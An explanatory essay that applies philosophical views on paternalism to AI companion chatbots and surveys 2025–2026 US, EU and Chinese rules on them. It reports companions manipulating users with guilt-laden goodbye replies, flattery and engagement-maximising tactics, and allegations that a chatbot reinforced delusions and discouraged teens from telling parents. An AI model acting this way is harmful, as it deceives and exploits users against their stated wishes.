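Mill argues in *On Liberty* that society should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, because they care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does and know their own feelings and circumstances far better. Society has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of the person in question. Mill thought the strongest reason was that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly, because majorities tend to treat whatever they find distasteful as an injury. That worry applies to romance with a chatbot, which many people find distasteful without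 having tried it.

The argument from knowledge is weaker against interference by a provider than by a government. A company with a year of Nora's chats may know things about her habits that she has forgotten, although it doesn't know what the late nights are like for her.

Mill did not object to giving people advice, even if unwanted. He also allowed force in a few cases. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, Mill thought a passer-by could pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall in the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Mill presumably meant something more extreme than being engrossed in a chat at 2 a.m., since otherwise being engrossed in a novel would count too.

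In *Paternalism*, Dworkin objects that an argument from good consequences can support a presumption against interference but not a complete ban on it. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, defends the complete ban by distinguishing freedom from autonomy. Freedom is the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy is the right to make one's own self-regarding choices and take responsibility for the results. Locking Nora out at midnight might give her more freedom the next day, because she would have the energy to do what she wanted, but someone else would have made the decision for her. Arneson also argues that impulsive acts can express a person's character just as well as considered ones.

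### Feinberg's line between soft and hard paternalism

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the standard modern treatment, Joel Feinberg tried to protect people from accidents like the one on the bridge without letting the state overrule their considered decisions. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or briefly to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits overriding voluntary choices, and Feinberg rejected it as a ground for criminal laws.

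Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice can be less voluntary because of coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, bad reasoning or a lack of careful thought. How voluntary a choice has to be depends on what is at stake. Feinberg would presumably require little voluntariness for a decision to lose an hour's sleep, and much more for a decision to spend one's savings on gifts for a companion.

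Later regret does not make a choice involuntary. Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough, a soft paternalist cannot justify stopping them for the sake of their future selves. By the same reasoning, Nora's misery at noon would not justify cutting her off at two that morning. It would matter, though, if she regularly stayed much longer than she expected, because she would then be mistaken about a relevant fact.

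Critics doubt that voluntariness can settle whether others may interfere. Szerletics points out in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* that voluntariness is a matter of degree and that nobody can set the threshold objectively. By 2005 Arneson had changed his mind about paternalism, and argued that soft paternalists face objections from both sides. If people have a right to run their own lives, it is unclear why it should cover only their careful choices, since a country's right to govern itself includes the right to base its economic policy on delusions. If the aim is instead to protect people from ruin, the fact that someone made a disastrous choice carefully does not clearly rule out interference. Arneson adds that people differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they choose, and that ignoring this makes a rule of non-interference look better than it should.

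### Parry's right to control one's own good

LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) describes the philosopher Jonathan Parry's new explanation of what is wrong with paternalism. Parry holds that competent people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they have a right to control how others use their bodies and property. On his view, someone who tries to benefit a competent person without adequately consulting that person's will infringes this right.

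In a talk with the same title, Parry (2024) concluded that once we reject a benefit, other people may not use it to justify what they do to us. Suppose Nora tells a friend to leave her companion app alone, but the friend deletes it so that Nora will sleep. Even if the friend is right that she would be better off, that cannot justify deleting the app. The friend would need another reason, such as a danger to somebody else.

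Parry's principle explains why paternalism can be wrong even when the paternalist has judged correctly, and it doesn't require a threshold of carefulness for every choice. It is harder to apply to laws because they affect everyone at once. If 70% of users would welcome a compulsory midnight limit and 30% would reject it, the benefit to the 70% could still count in the law's favour. But the principle seems to rule out defending the restriction on the other 30% by saying that they will sleep better.

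Arneson's objection to Feinberg would also apply to Parry if the right were absolute. Arneson considers it fanatical to uphold a right whatever the consequences, since the good at stake can be enormous and the interference trivial, as with seat belts. *Paternalism and Exclusion* also rejects the general strategy of treating a person's well-being as a reason that others may not act on.

### Conly, Thaler and Sunstein, and Sugden

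Conly's *Against Autonomy* argues that governments should ban some of the ways people harm themselves. She would ban cigarettes, make restaurants serve smaller portions and limit how much debt people can take on. She starts with a person about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. Anyone would grab the person's arm, even if the person had been told it was antifreeze and refused to believe it. Conly thinks many everyday mistakes are similar, because people misjudge how to reach their own goals and better information often fails to help. Motorcyclists who ride without helmets "sort of know" the danger, but may never have vividly imagined life after a serious injury.

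Conly finds no natural boundary between voluntary and involuntary choices, or between informed and uninformed ones, so her only test is whether an intervention's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including psychological ones. She wants elected governments to apply this test, and argues that because everyone reasons badly, no one can claim a right to rule others on the grounds of superior judgement.

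The case for a ban depends heavily on who weighs its benefits and drawbacks. A reviewer for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, who had smoked for 35 years and enjoyed every cigarette, accused Conly of ignoring many of a smoking ban's drawbacks and imagining benefits. A ban on AI companions could go wrong in the same way if officials counted users' lost sleep but not their pleasure.

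Thaler and Sunstein take a milder position, which they call libertarian paternalism. They argue that design always steers people. A cafeteria has to put some dish at the front, and that dish will sell better. Since there is no neutral arrangement, the manager may as well choose one that leaves customers better off by their own judgement, as long as they can easily take something else. A companion app without a time limit also has a default, which is to continue indefinitely.

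Conly replies that nudges of this kind give us "the worst of both worlds". They exploit people's biases instead of reasoning with them, so they don't respect people's ability to choose, and they still let people smoke.

The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism* (2008) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that although every arrangement influences people, not every arrangement is paternalistic. A cafeteria manager can put dishes where customers will easily find what they want to buy, without deciding what would be good for them. Sugden thinks people have an interest in being able to get whatever they want at the time, even if they wanted something different yesterday. He also doubts that a planner could find out what customers "really" want. With Infante and Lecouteux, he argues that there may be no consistent inner self to consult.

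Sugden's reply works well for a cafeteria, which doesn't change how hungry its customers are, but it is less convincing for a companion, whose next message can affect whether the user wants to continue. A company that promised only to serve whatever Nora wanted at the time would still have to decide how much the companion should encourage her to want more.

### How the views apply to the four measures

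The verdicts in this table are inferences, since most of these writers had other products in mind.

| View | AI notice | Default time limit | Ban on manipulative goodbyes | Ban on romantic companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Yes, like a label on poison | Yes, if it works as a warning | Yes, as a restriction on sellers | No |
| Feinberg | Yes, it prevents a mistake | Yes, as a check that the user wants to go on | Yes, it protects a voluntary choice | No, if users choose voluntarily enough |
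| Parry | Yes, as protection from deception | Only if users can easily refuse it | Yes, as protection from the company | Not for the good of users who reject it |
| Conly | Yes, though it may achieve little | Yes, or a compulsory limit if that works better | Yes, if it works at a reasonable cost | Only if the benefits exceed the costs |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Yes | Yes, this is a typical nudge | Probably, since the replies steer users badly | No, it removes an option |
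| Sugden | Yes, as information | Better as an option that users can choose | Probably, if the replies obstruct leaving | No |

The time limit is acceptable to Mill only if it is very easy to remove. He opposed taxing alcohol just to make it harder to get, because he thought this differed from prohibition only in degree. He also opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because this inconvenienced everyone when only some people drank too much. A limit that Nora could switch off with one tap would be little more than a reminder of the time, but one she had to search through four menus to remove would be more like a limit on the number of pubs.

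The purpose of a measure also matters. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) distinguishes correcting people by their own standards, including those of their ideal self, from correcting them by outside standards. Supporters of a time limit can appeal to Nora's own wish to sleep. Supporters of a ban on romantic companions might also appeal to a user's own wish for a human partner, but many would rely on a view of what love should be that a contented user does not share.

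Only Conly might accept the romance ban, but the links between companion use and lower wellbeing are too small and uncertain to meet her test. A ban could also cause existing users serious distress, as past removals of romantic role-play seem to have done. Better evidence of harm could change Conly's answer, but Feinberg and Parry would still object to overriding a competent adult's voluntary choice.

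### When a company designs the temptation

If a company trained Nora's companion to keep people talking, it is debatable whether the harm is self-regarding. Mill discussed a similar problem. He thought that if people are free to do something, others must be free to advise them to do it, but he was less sure about advisers who make a living from it. He asked whether a law that permits gambling may still forbid keeping a gambling house. It seems inconsistent to punish the keeper and let the gambler go free, but people might also choose better without pressure from those who profit from one of the choices. Mill saw "considerable force" in this second argument but declined to settle the question.

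Mill was more definite about ordinary trade. People can use almost anything to excess, and sellers profit when they do. He did not think this justified banning alcohol, because moderate drinkers need somebody to sell it to them. But he called the sellers' interest in drunkenness "a real evil" that justified restrictions the state could not otherwise impose. A company that earns more when its users stay up late has a similar interest in excessive use.

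Mill considered selling a social act, which society may in principle regulate. But he objected to the ban on importing opium into China because a rule aimed at sellers can still violate the liberty of buyers. Banning companies from manipulating users who try to say goodbye to a companion would remove a sales technique and leave users the companion, whereas banning romantic companions would take away what those users came for, even if only the company could be prosecuted.

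Some people choose a jealous, clingy character because they enjoy the drama, and for them "don't go" may be part of the story they asked for. A careful rule could forbid such replies by default but allow them where the user has clearly requested them.

### Why a ban on manipulation needs no paternalism

Laws against fraud protect a customer's good by forbidding sellers to lie. We can justify these laws without claiming that the customer chose badly, because the seller has wronged the customer. Mill counts deceit and taking unfair advantage of people among the acts that injure others, so even his strict principle lets society forbid them.

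The same reasoning supports a ban on manipulative replies to goodbyes. Nora tells her companion she is leaving. It replies that it will suffer alone, which is false, or at least something the company has no good reason to believe, and she stays. The company has used deception to reverse a decision she had already made. A rule against this protects her choice rather than overriding it, so it would be justified even if she slept well afterwards. The evidence that such replies prolong chats without making them more enjoyable strengthens the case.

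Only some of these tactics are deceptive. The one that kept people longest in the experiments was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, and the hint might be true. To forbid it, a regulator would need an account of manipulation that did not depend on lying, such as pressure that bypasses a person's judgement. That account would have to distinguish the hint from a good cliffhanger at the end of a novel's chapter. One relevant difference is that the companion gives the hint in response to a user who has just said they want to stop.

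The argument doesn't apply when a product is candid and people still overuse it. An AI companion might tell users plainly that it is software, show how long they have been chatting, and let them leave at once without pleading with them to stay. Nora might still talk to it until three in the morning because she finds it funny and kind. The company wouldn't have lied to her or obstructed her, so a compulsory limit would have to be justified by her own good or by harm to others.

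A harder case lies between this product and the manipulative one. Suppose the company's data show that Nora cannot resist messages about her late father, and the system learns to mention him at eleven every night. Each message may be true and even comforting, but the system is using a weakness that the company can see and Nora may not have noticed. This seems to take unfair advantage of her, which extends the argument beyond lies. But if the argument covered every product that holds people's attention by learning what they like, it would forbid much of what users value about personalisation. The argument is clearest when the technique works against something the user has said they want, such as going to bed.

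### Chatting as a form of fiction

People can care about a companion even when they know it is artificial. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) explain this by treating conversations with chatbots as a way of engaging with fiction. They build on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. A cup can be a stethoscope in a game of doctors, and a novel similarly directs its readers to imagine certain things. Someone watching a horror film about snakes can feel afraid without believing there are snakes in the room.

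On this view, the chatbot's messages direct the user's imagination in the same way, except that they respond to what the user says, so the user helps create the fiction. One woman who had set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend said she didn't believe he was real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real". Another compared her relationship to reading romance novels.

If that describes most users, the AI notice corrects a mistake few of them make. Mill's argument for labels is also harder to apply to them. He thought a buyer could not wish to remain ignorant that a drug was poisonous, but someone absorbed in a story may well prefer not to be told every ten minutes that it is made up, as a theatre audience would. One clear notice at the start would inform users without spoiling the fiction. Repeated reminders are easier to justify for people who seem to have lost track of what is real.

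The comparison with fiction also supports leaving adults free to have romantic companions, since few people would now ban romance novels. But Voinea and colleagues do not conclude that companies are as blameless as novelists. They hold makers responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and prevented, and compare three kinds of maker:

| | Novelist | Game developer | AI company |
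|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user can change** | Nothing in the text | Some things, within the game's rules | Much of the story and the character |
| **What the maker can see** | Little about how people read | Patterns across players | Individual conversations |
| **Control after release** | Almost none | Updates and new rules | Continuous |

In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself, and reports of suicides among young male readers followed. Goethe could not watch his readers or change the copies they owned. An AI company has less control than a novelist over the exact words a user sees, because the user helps to produce them, but it can notice harmful patterns and alter the product within days. Voinea and colleagues argue that this ability makes the company more responsible than a novelist, even though it cannot predict any particular reply.

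They add that companies design companions as "leaky" fiction, in which the boundary with real life is weak. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and an ending, a companion is available all day in something that looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers what the user said, and may tell them that it missed them yesterday. Most people can probably keep the fiction separate from real life, but some cannot, and the company could have foreseen that.

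One objection is that this seems to reward companies for not looking at their users' chats, since a provider that can't read them, as in Meta's incognito mode, will foresee less harm. Voinea and colleagues can answer that some risks are predictable from the design alone. A company can expect some users to become attached to a companion that claims to miss them without reading anyone's messages. The theory also does not describe the users who may be in most danger, because people in delusional conversations are not pretending.

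Some of the proposed remedies would also damage the fiction that other users have chosen. Voinea and colleagues suggest disclaimers, tools that show people how much they chat, and outside audits, none of which would change the story much. But they also suggest limiting memory and removing human traits such as speaking in the first person, without which a romantic character would hardly work. A company may have a duty to reduce foreseeable harm, but that doesn't settle how far it may reduce contented users' enjoyment to protect vulnerable users.

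### When the provider acts for the user's good

A company that tempts users can also act paternalistically towards them. It may design its assistant to refuse to play a lover, redirect a lonely user towards friends, or gradually become less affectionate with somebody who seems too attached. The user may object to all three, but some are more clearly interference than others.

A company that refuses a request is usually closer to declining to take part than to interfering. Mill thought that we may avoid people whose conduct we dislike, because this exercises our own freedom without oppressing theirs. A bookshop that doesn't stock erotica leaves its customers free to buy it elsewhere. Teaching notes from Pomona College make a related point about states, whose citizens may not want to help enforce wicked contracts, whatever they think about paternalism. A company can likewise have its own reasons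 for not offering romance, without claiming that it would be bad for the user.

This defence is weaker if the company has already been providing what it now refuses, because somebody who has spent two years with a companion and paid for a subscription cannot simply take the relationship elsewhere. It is also weaker if there are few alternatives. Most people in the UK survey who used AI for companionship used general assistants. If the few companies that make these assistants all refused the same thing, the effect on many users would be close to a ban, even though no legislature had voted for one.

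Whether redirecting a user counts as interference depends on whose aims it serves. London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that an AI system assists people only if it helps them advance their own plans, and they contrast this with unjustified paternalism. If Nora has told her AI companion that she wants to be asleep by midnight, a reminder at 11:45 is assistance. If she has said that she likes staying up and doesn't want to hear about it, the same reminder every night starts to become interference, though it is mild and she can ignore it.

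Secretly cooling the companion's tone is the hardest to defend. The user hasn't agreed to it, can't argue with it, and may think they have done something wrong. Arneson describes a person who exaggerates the risks of smoking so that a friend, Sally, will quit. The deception overrides Sally's own view of what matters. A company that made its companion seem to lose interest in Nora would deceive her in much the same way, and would have little basis for objecting to a rival whose companion pretended to be heartbroken. It could avoid the problem by telling her that it limits affectionate replies after long sessions and letting her decide whether to stay.

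Bengtson and Midtgaard argue in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships* that closeness does not make paternalistic interference less wrong, even when the person interfering is better placed to know what would help, though people often allow a spouse to interfere more than a stranger. If they are right, a company could not justify more interference by an AI companion on the ground that it has become close to the user, even after a year of intimate chats.

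Detailed knowledge of a user may even weaken the provider's case for interfering. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that a general law has an advantage over paternalism between individuals, because it does not single anyone out and so carries less risk of stigma. A time limit that appears only after the system has classified Nora as dependent implies a judgement about her that a default limit for everyone does not. But the targeted limit would not affect the many users without a problem, which is a real advantage when a small minority accounts for most of the emotional use. A provider could keep much of that advantage without secretly classifying anyone by showing all users how long they chat and offering them a limit.

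## What do laws require of companion products?

US state laws give adults who use companion products two main protections. The product must make clear that it is an AI, and the company must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Time limits, bans on romance and rules against clingy behaviour generally protect only users under 18. Legislators have therefore acted mainly to protect minors, although nearly all the trials of companion chat recruited adults. They can argue that children need protection before the evidence is complete, and that the philosophical case against paternalism concerns adults.

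### The twelve state laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

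| Demand | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | All 12 | Some states require repeated notices. Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots claiming to any user that they are human |
| Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | All 12 | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps if the signs are repeated or severe |
| Extra safeguards for minors | 10 (not New York or Rhode Island) | Colorado, and in some cases Georgia, require companies to estimate users' ages |
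| No posing as a mental health professional | Several | Colorado adds other professions, including dietitians and lawyers |

Most limits on design are part of the safeguards for minors. Companies typically must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from offering points or rewards for continued use, or from discouraging a child from asking adults for help. Most of these laws apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids companies to offer minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in any of the harmful interactions it lists.

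The laws also differ in which products they cover. Most cover chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship, but those in five states cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. The difference matters because most people in the UK survey who used AI for companionship used general assistants. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, not on how the company markets it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that makers of general-purpose chatbots may remain unsure whether this definition covers their products.

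### California's two laws

California's first law on companion products, SB 243, dates from October 2025. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The company must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The law doesn't prohibit a companion from pleading with an adult to keep chatting. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

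An earlier draft of the bill would have given adults more protection. According to a California Assembly analysis, the draft required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving any user rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. It also required regular third-party audits. Legislators dropped the rule on rewards and replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support as a result, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

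California took up audits again in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to Lecher (2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), the law commemorates Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law.

The enacted text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion, and to reduce the risks it finds. From July 2027, a child's companion must by default have no lasting memory of past conversations and send no push notifications. It must also limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

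The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from:

- expressing romantic interest in the child
- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- using flattery out of proportion to the context

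SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement safeguards start on 1 July 2027, so there seems to be a six-month gap.

### What a California auditor may see

A company that allows children to use its companion must have its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before releasing the product if that is later. Further audits follow every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could exclude many makers of specialised companion apps while including the biggest makers of general assistants.

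The auditor may see all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit. To protect trade secrets, security or users' privacy, the company can require the auditor to read it on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't specifically grant access to chat logs, reward models or the results of live tests. An auditor could argue that these are necessary, but the main task is to establish whether the company has adopted suitable policies and followed them, rather than to test the product itself.

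The company sends the attorney general a summary of the auditor's report and publishes a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, possibly with redactions, and must keep it confidential. A June 2026 draft of the law, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have let qualified researchers read the reports, but the enacted law does not.

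### New York's ban on twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds to the state's existing companion law, which had no special safeguards for minors. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not provide to users under 18:

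1. suggesting that the companion is human, alive or has emotions
2. claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. presenting output as the companion's own opinions or emotional appeals
4. flattery or sycophancy
5. raising the user's emotions without being asked
6. using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
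7. deceiving minors about the companion's mechanical nature
8. any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation
9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
10. encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
11. optimising engagement in ways that override the companion's safety guardrails
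12. sexually explicit content

The first five items closely match what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking behaviour. The sixth removes much of the memory that companion apps advertise, although in Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to how much adults liked the chatbot. The eleventh still allows a company to train a companion to prolong conversations with children, as long as this doesn't override its safety rules or involve another banned feature.

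The law applies to almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, so it covers assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots and technical or research tools, but only if they can't discuss anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

The law affects adults because a company may provide the listed features only after checking that the user isn't a minor. Clicking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. Unless regulations set other methods, the company must offer more than one way to check, including one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the age-check information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

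Under S9051B, if Nora refuses to prove her age, her companion can no longer tell her that it cares about her or ask about yesterday's bad news. If she does prove it, the law gives her no further protection, so it does not stop the companion from flattering her, claiming to have feelings or encouraging her to keep their conversations secret.

Some of the terms are also vague. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "that's a great essay topic" could be encouraging the child or flattering them. California's rule on disproportionate flattery leaves more room for ordinary kindness.

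### The European Union and China

The European Union has no law specifically for companions, but its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) protects adults as well as children. Article 5 prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and the same harm threshold applies. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

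A companion that lied to keep its user talking could meet the first part of the test, but a few extra minutes of chat would hardly count as significant harm. Article 5 would fit better if a companion manipulated somebody into abandoning medical treatment. Its list of vulnerabilities does not mention loneliness. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

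China's internet regulator published more specific draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave an emotional companion easily. These duties covered adults, so they would have applied to both Nora's late nights and the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, which means monitoring intimate chats. The final wording may differ.

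### The eight states' suits against OpenAI

American states can also use their general consumer protection laws, which cover adults. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They allege that the company hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

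Some of the claims concern children. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. The claims about deception are broader. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of claiming ChatGPT was safe while it did these things.

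OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and reminds people to take breaks, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is a poor guide to the heaviest users, since OpenAI's own study of voice users found that a small minority accounted for most of the emotional use.

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). At the end of October the suits were two weeks old and the allegations were unproven. If the states win on deception, companies would have a reason to be more truthful with adults about their products. Such a ruling would pose little legal risk to a company that is honest about its product but whose users stay up too late using it.

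### Where the rules stop

Companion laws generally define a companion product as something that converses, so they would not cover a video feed that learns only from watch time. Some social media laws do regulate feeds. California's AB 1709, which Newsom also signed in September, requires platforms to stop offering features such as autoplay and infinite scroll to users under 16, or to keep those users off. New York's SAFE for Kids Act gives parents some control over personalised feeds and overnight alerts. Its rules take effect on 25 January 2027 unless a court blocks them, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). But a feed of clips generated for one viewer, with no posts from other people, might not count as social media.

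These laws are also hard to apply to a model that someone downloads and runs at home. California's duties fall on whoever makes a companion available to a user, and New York's on whoever provides one. The maker of a companion app that runs on a phone would probably be covered, and could build in an AI notice and a link to a crisis line without seeing any chats. But when someone downloads a general model and writes their own companion character, the only obvious operator is that person.

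The table applies the rules to three cases. Several of the entries are inferences, because courts have not yet settled them.

| Rule | Protects adults from their own use? | Reaches a generated video feed? | Reaches a model run at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Only through the AI notice and crisis protocol | No, unless it also converses | Through an app's maker, if there is one |
| SB 1119 | Only if a company applies the child settings to everyone | No, unless it also converses | Through an app's maker, if there is one |
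| S9051B | Only until they prove their age | Possibly, if users direct it in words | Through an app's maker, if there is one |
| AB 1709 | No | For under-16s, if it counts as social media | Probably not |
| EU ban on manipulation | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Yes, on the same condition | Through the provider, but not the private user |
| Consumer protection law | Yes, against deception | Yes, against deception | Through a seller, if there is one |

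SB 1119 can affect adults because it lets a company apply the child settings to everyone instead of checking ages. Adults would then face the one-hour and two-hour limits until the company knew they were adults. This is the closest any of these American laws comes to a time limit for adults, and its only purpose is to protect children.

### The critics' case

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that age checks inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal information. The privacy objection is especially strong for companions, because a leak could link users' identities to their most intimate conversations. New York's rules on anonymity and deletion reduce this risk, but users still have to trust companies to follow them.

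Ambrose would instead let parents mark a device as a child's. Apps could check for the mark, and adult users would not have to do anything. California's main method is fairly similar, since the operating system or app store sends the app an age bracket. Under New York's law, adults who refuse an age check lose features they may want, whereas Ambrose's plan would give the adult version to children whose parents never set the mark.

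A second objection concerns free speech. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has sued New York over a law that requires social media sites to show warnings written by the state. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes this as making the sites act as the government's mouthpieces. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the group also argues that the SAFE for Kids Act violates the First Amendment. Neither suit concerns companions. An AI notice seems easier to defend than a warning that discourages use, because it states a plain fact. New York's ban on opinions and flattery is more open to challenge, since it restricts what a chatbot may say. Its supporters describe it as a rule about product design. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy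 group that backed the law, calling such features "dangerous, and even deadly" for young people.

Ambrose also thinks that legislators have copied ineffective rules from social media, including time limits, along with the idea of online addiction. This criticism has some support. A California Senate analysis of SB 1119 refers to studies of chatbots' "addictive nature", although researchers still dispute whether addiction is the right concept. Time limits also treat long conversations as harmful whatever they contain, and session length is a poor guide to regret.

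The criticism applies less to rules about particular tactics. To justify California's ban on discouraging children from taking breaks, lawmakers need evidence that companions use such tactics and that the tactics work, but not that chatbots are addictive. De Freitas and colleagues found evidence of both, though their experiments tested only adults, whom the ban does not protect.
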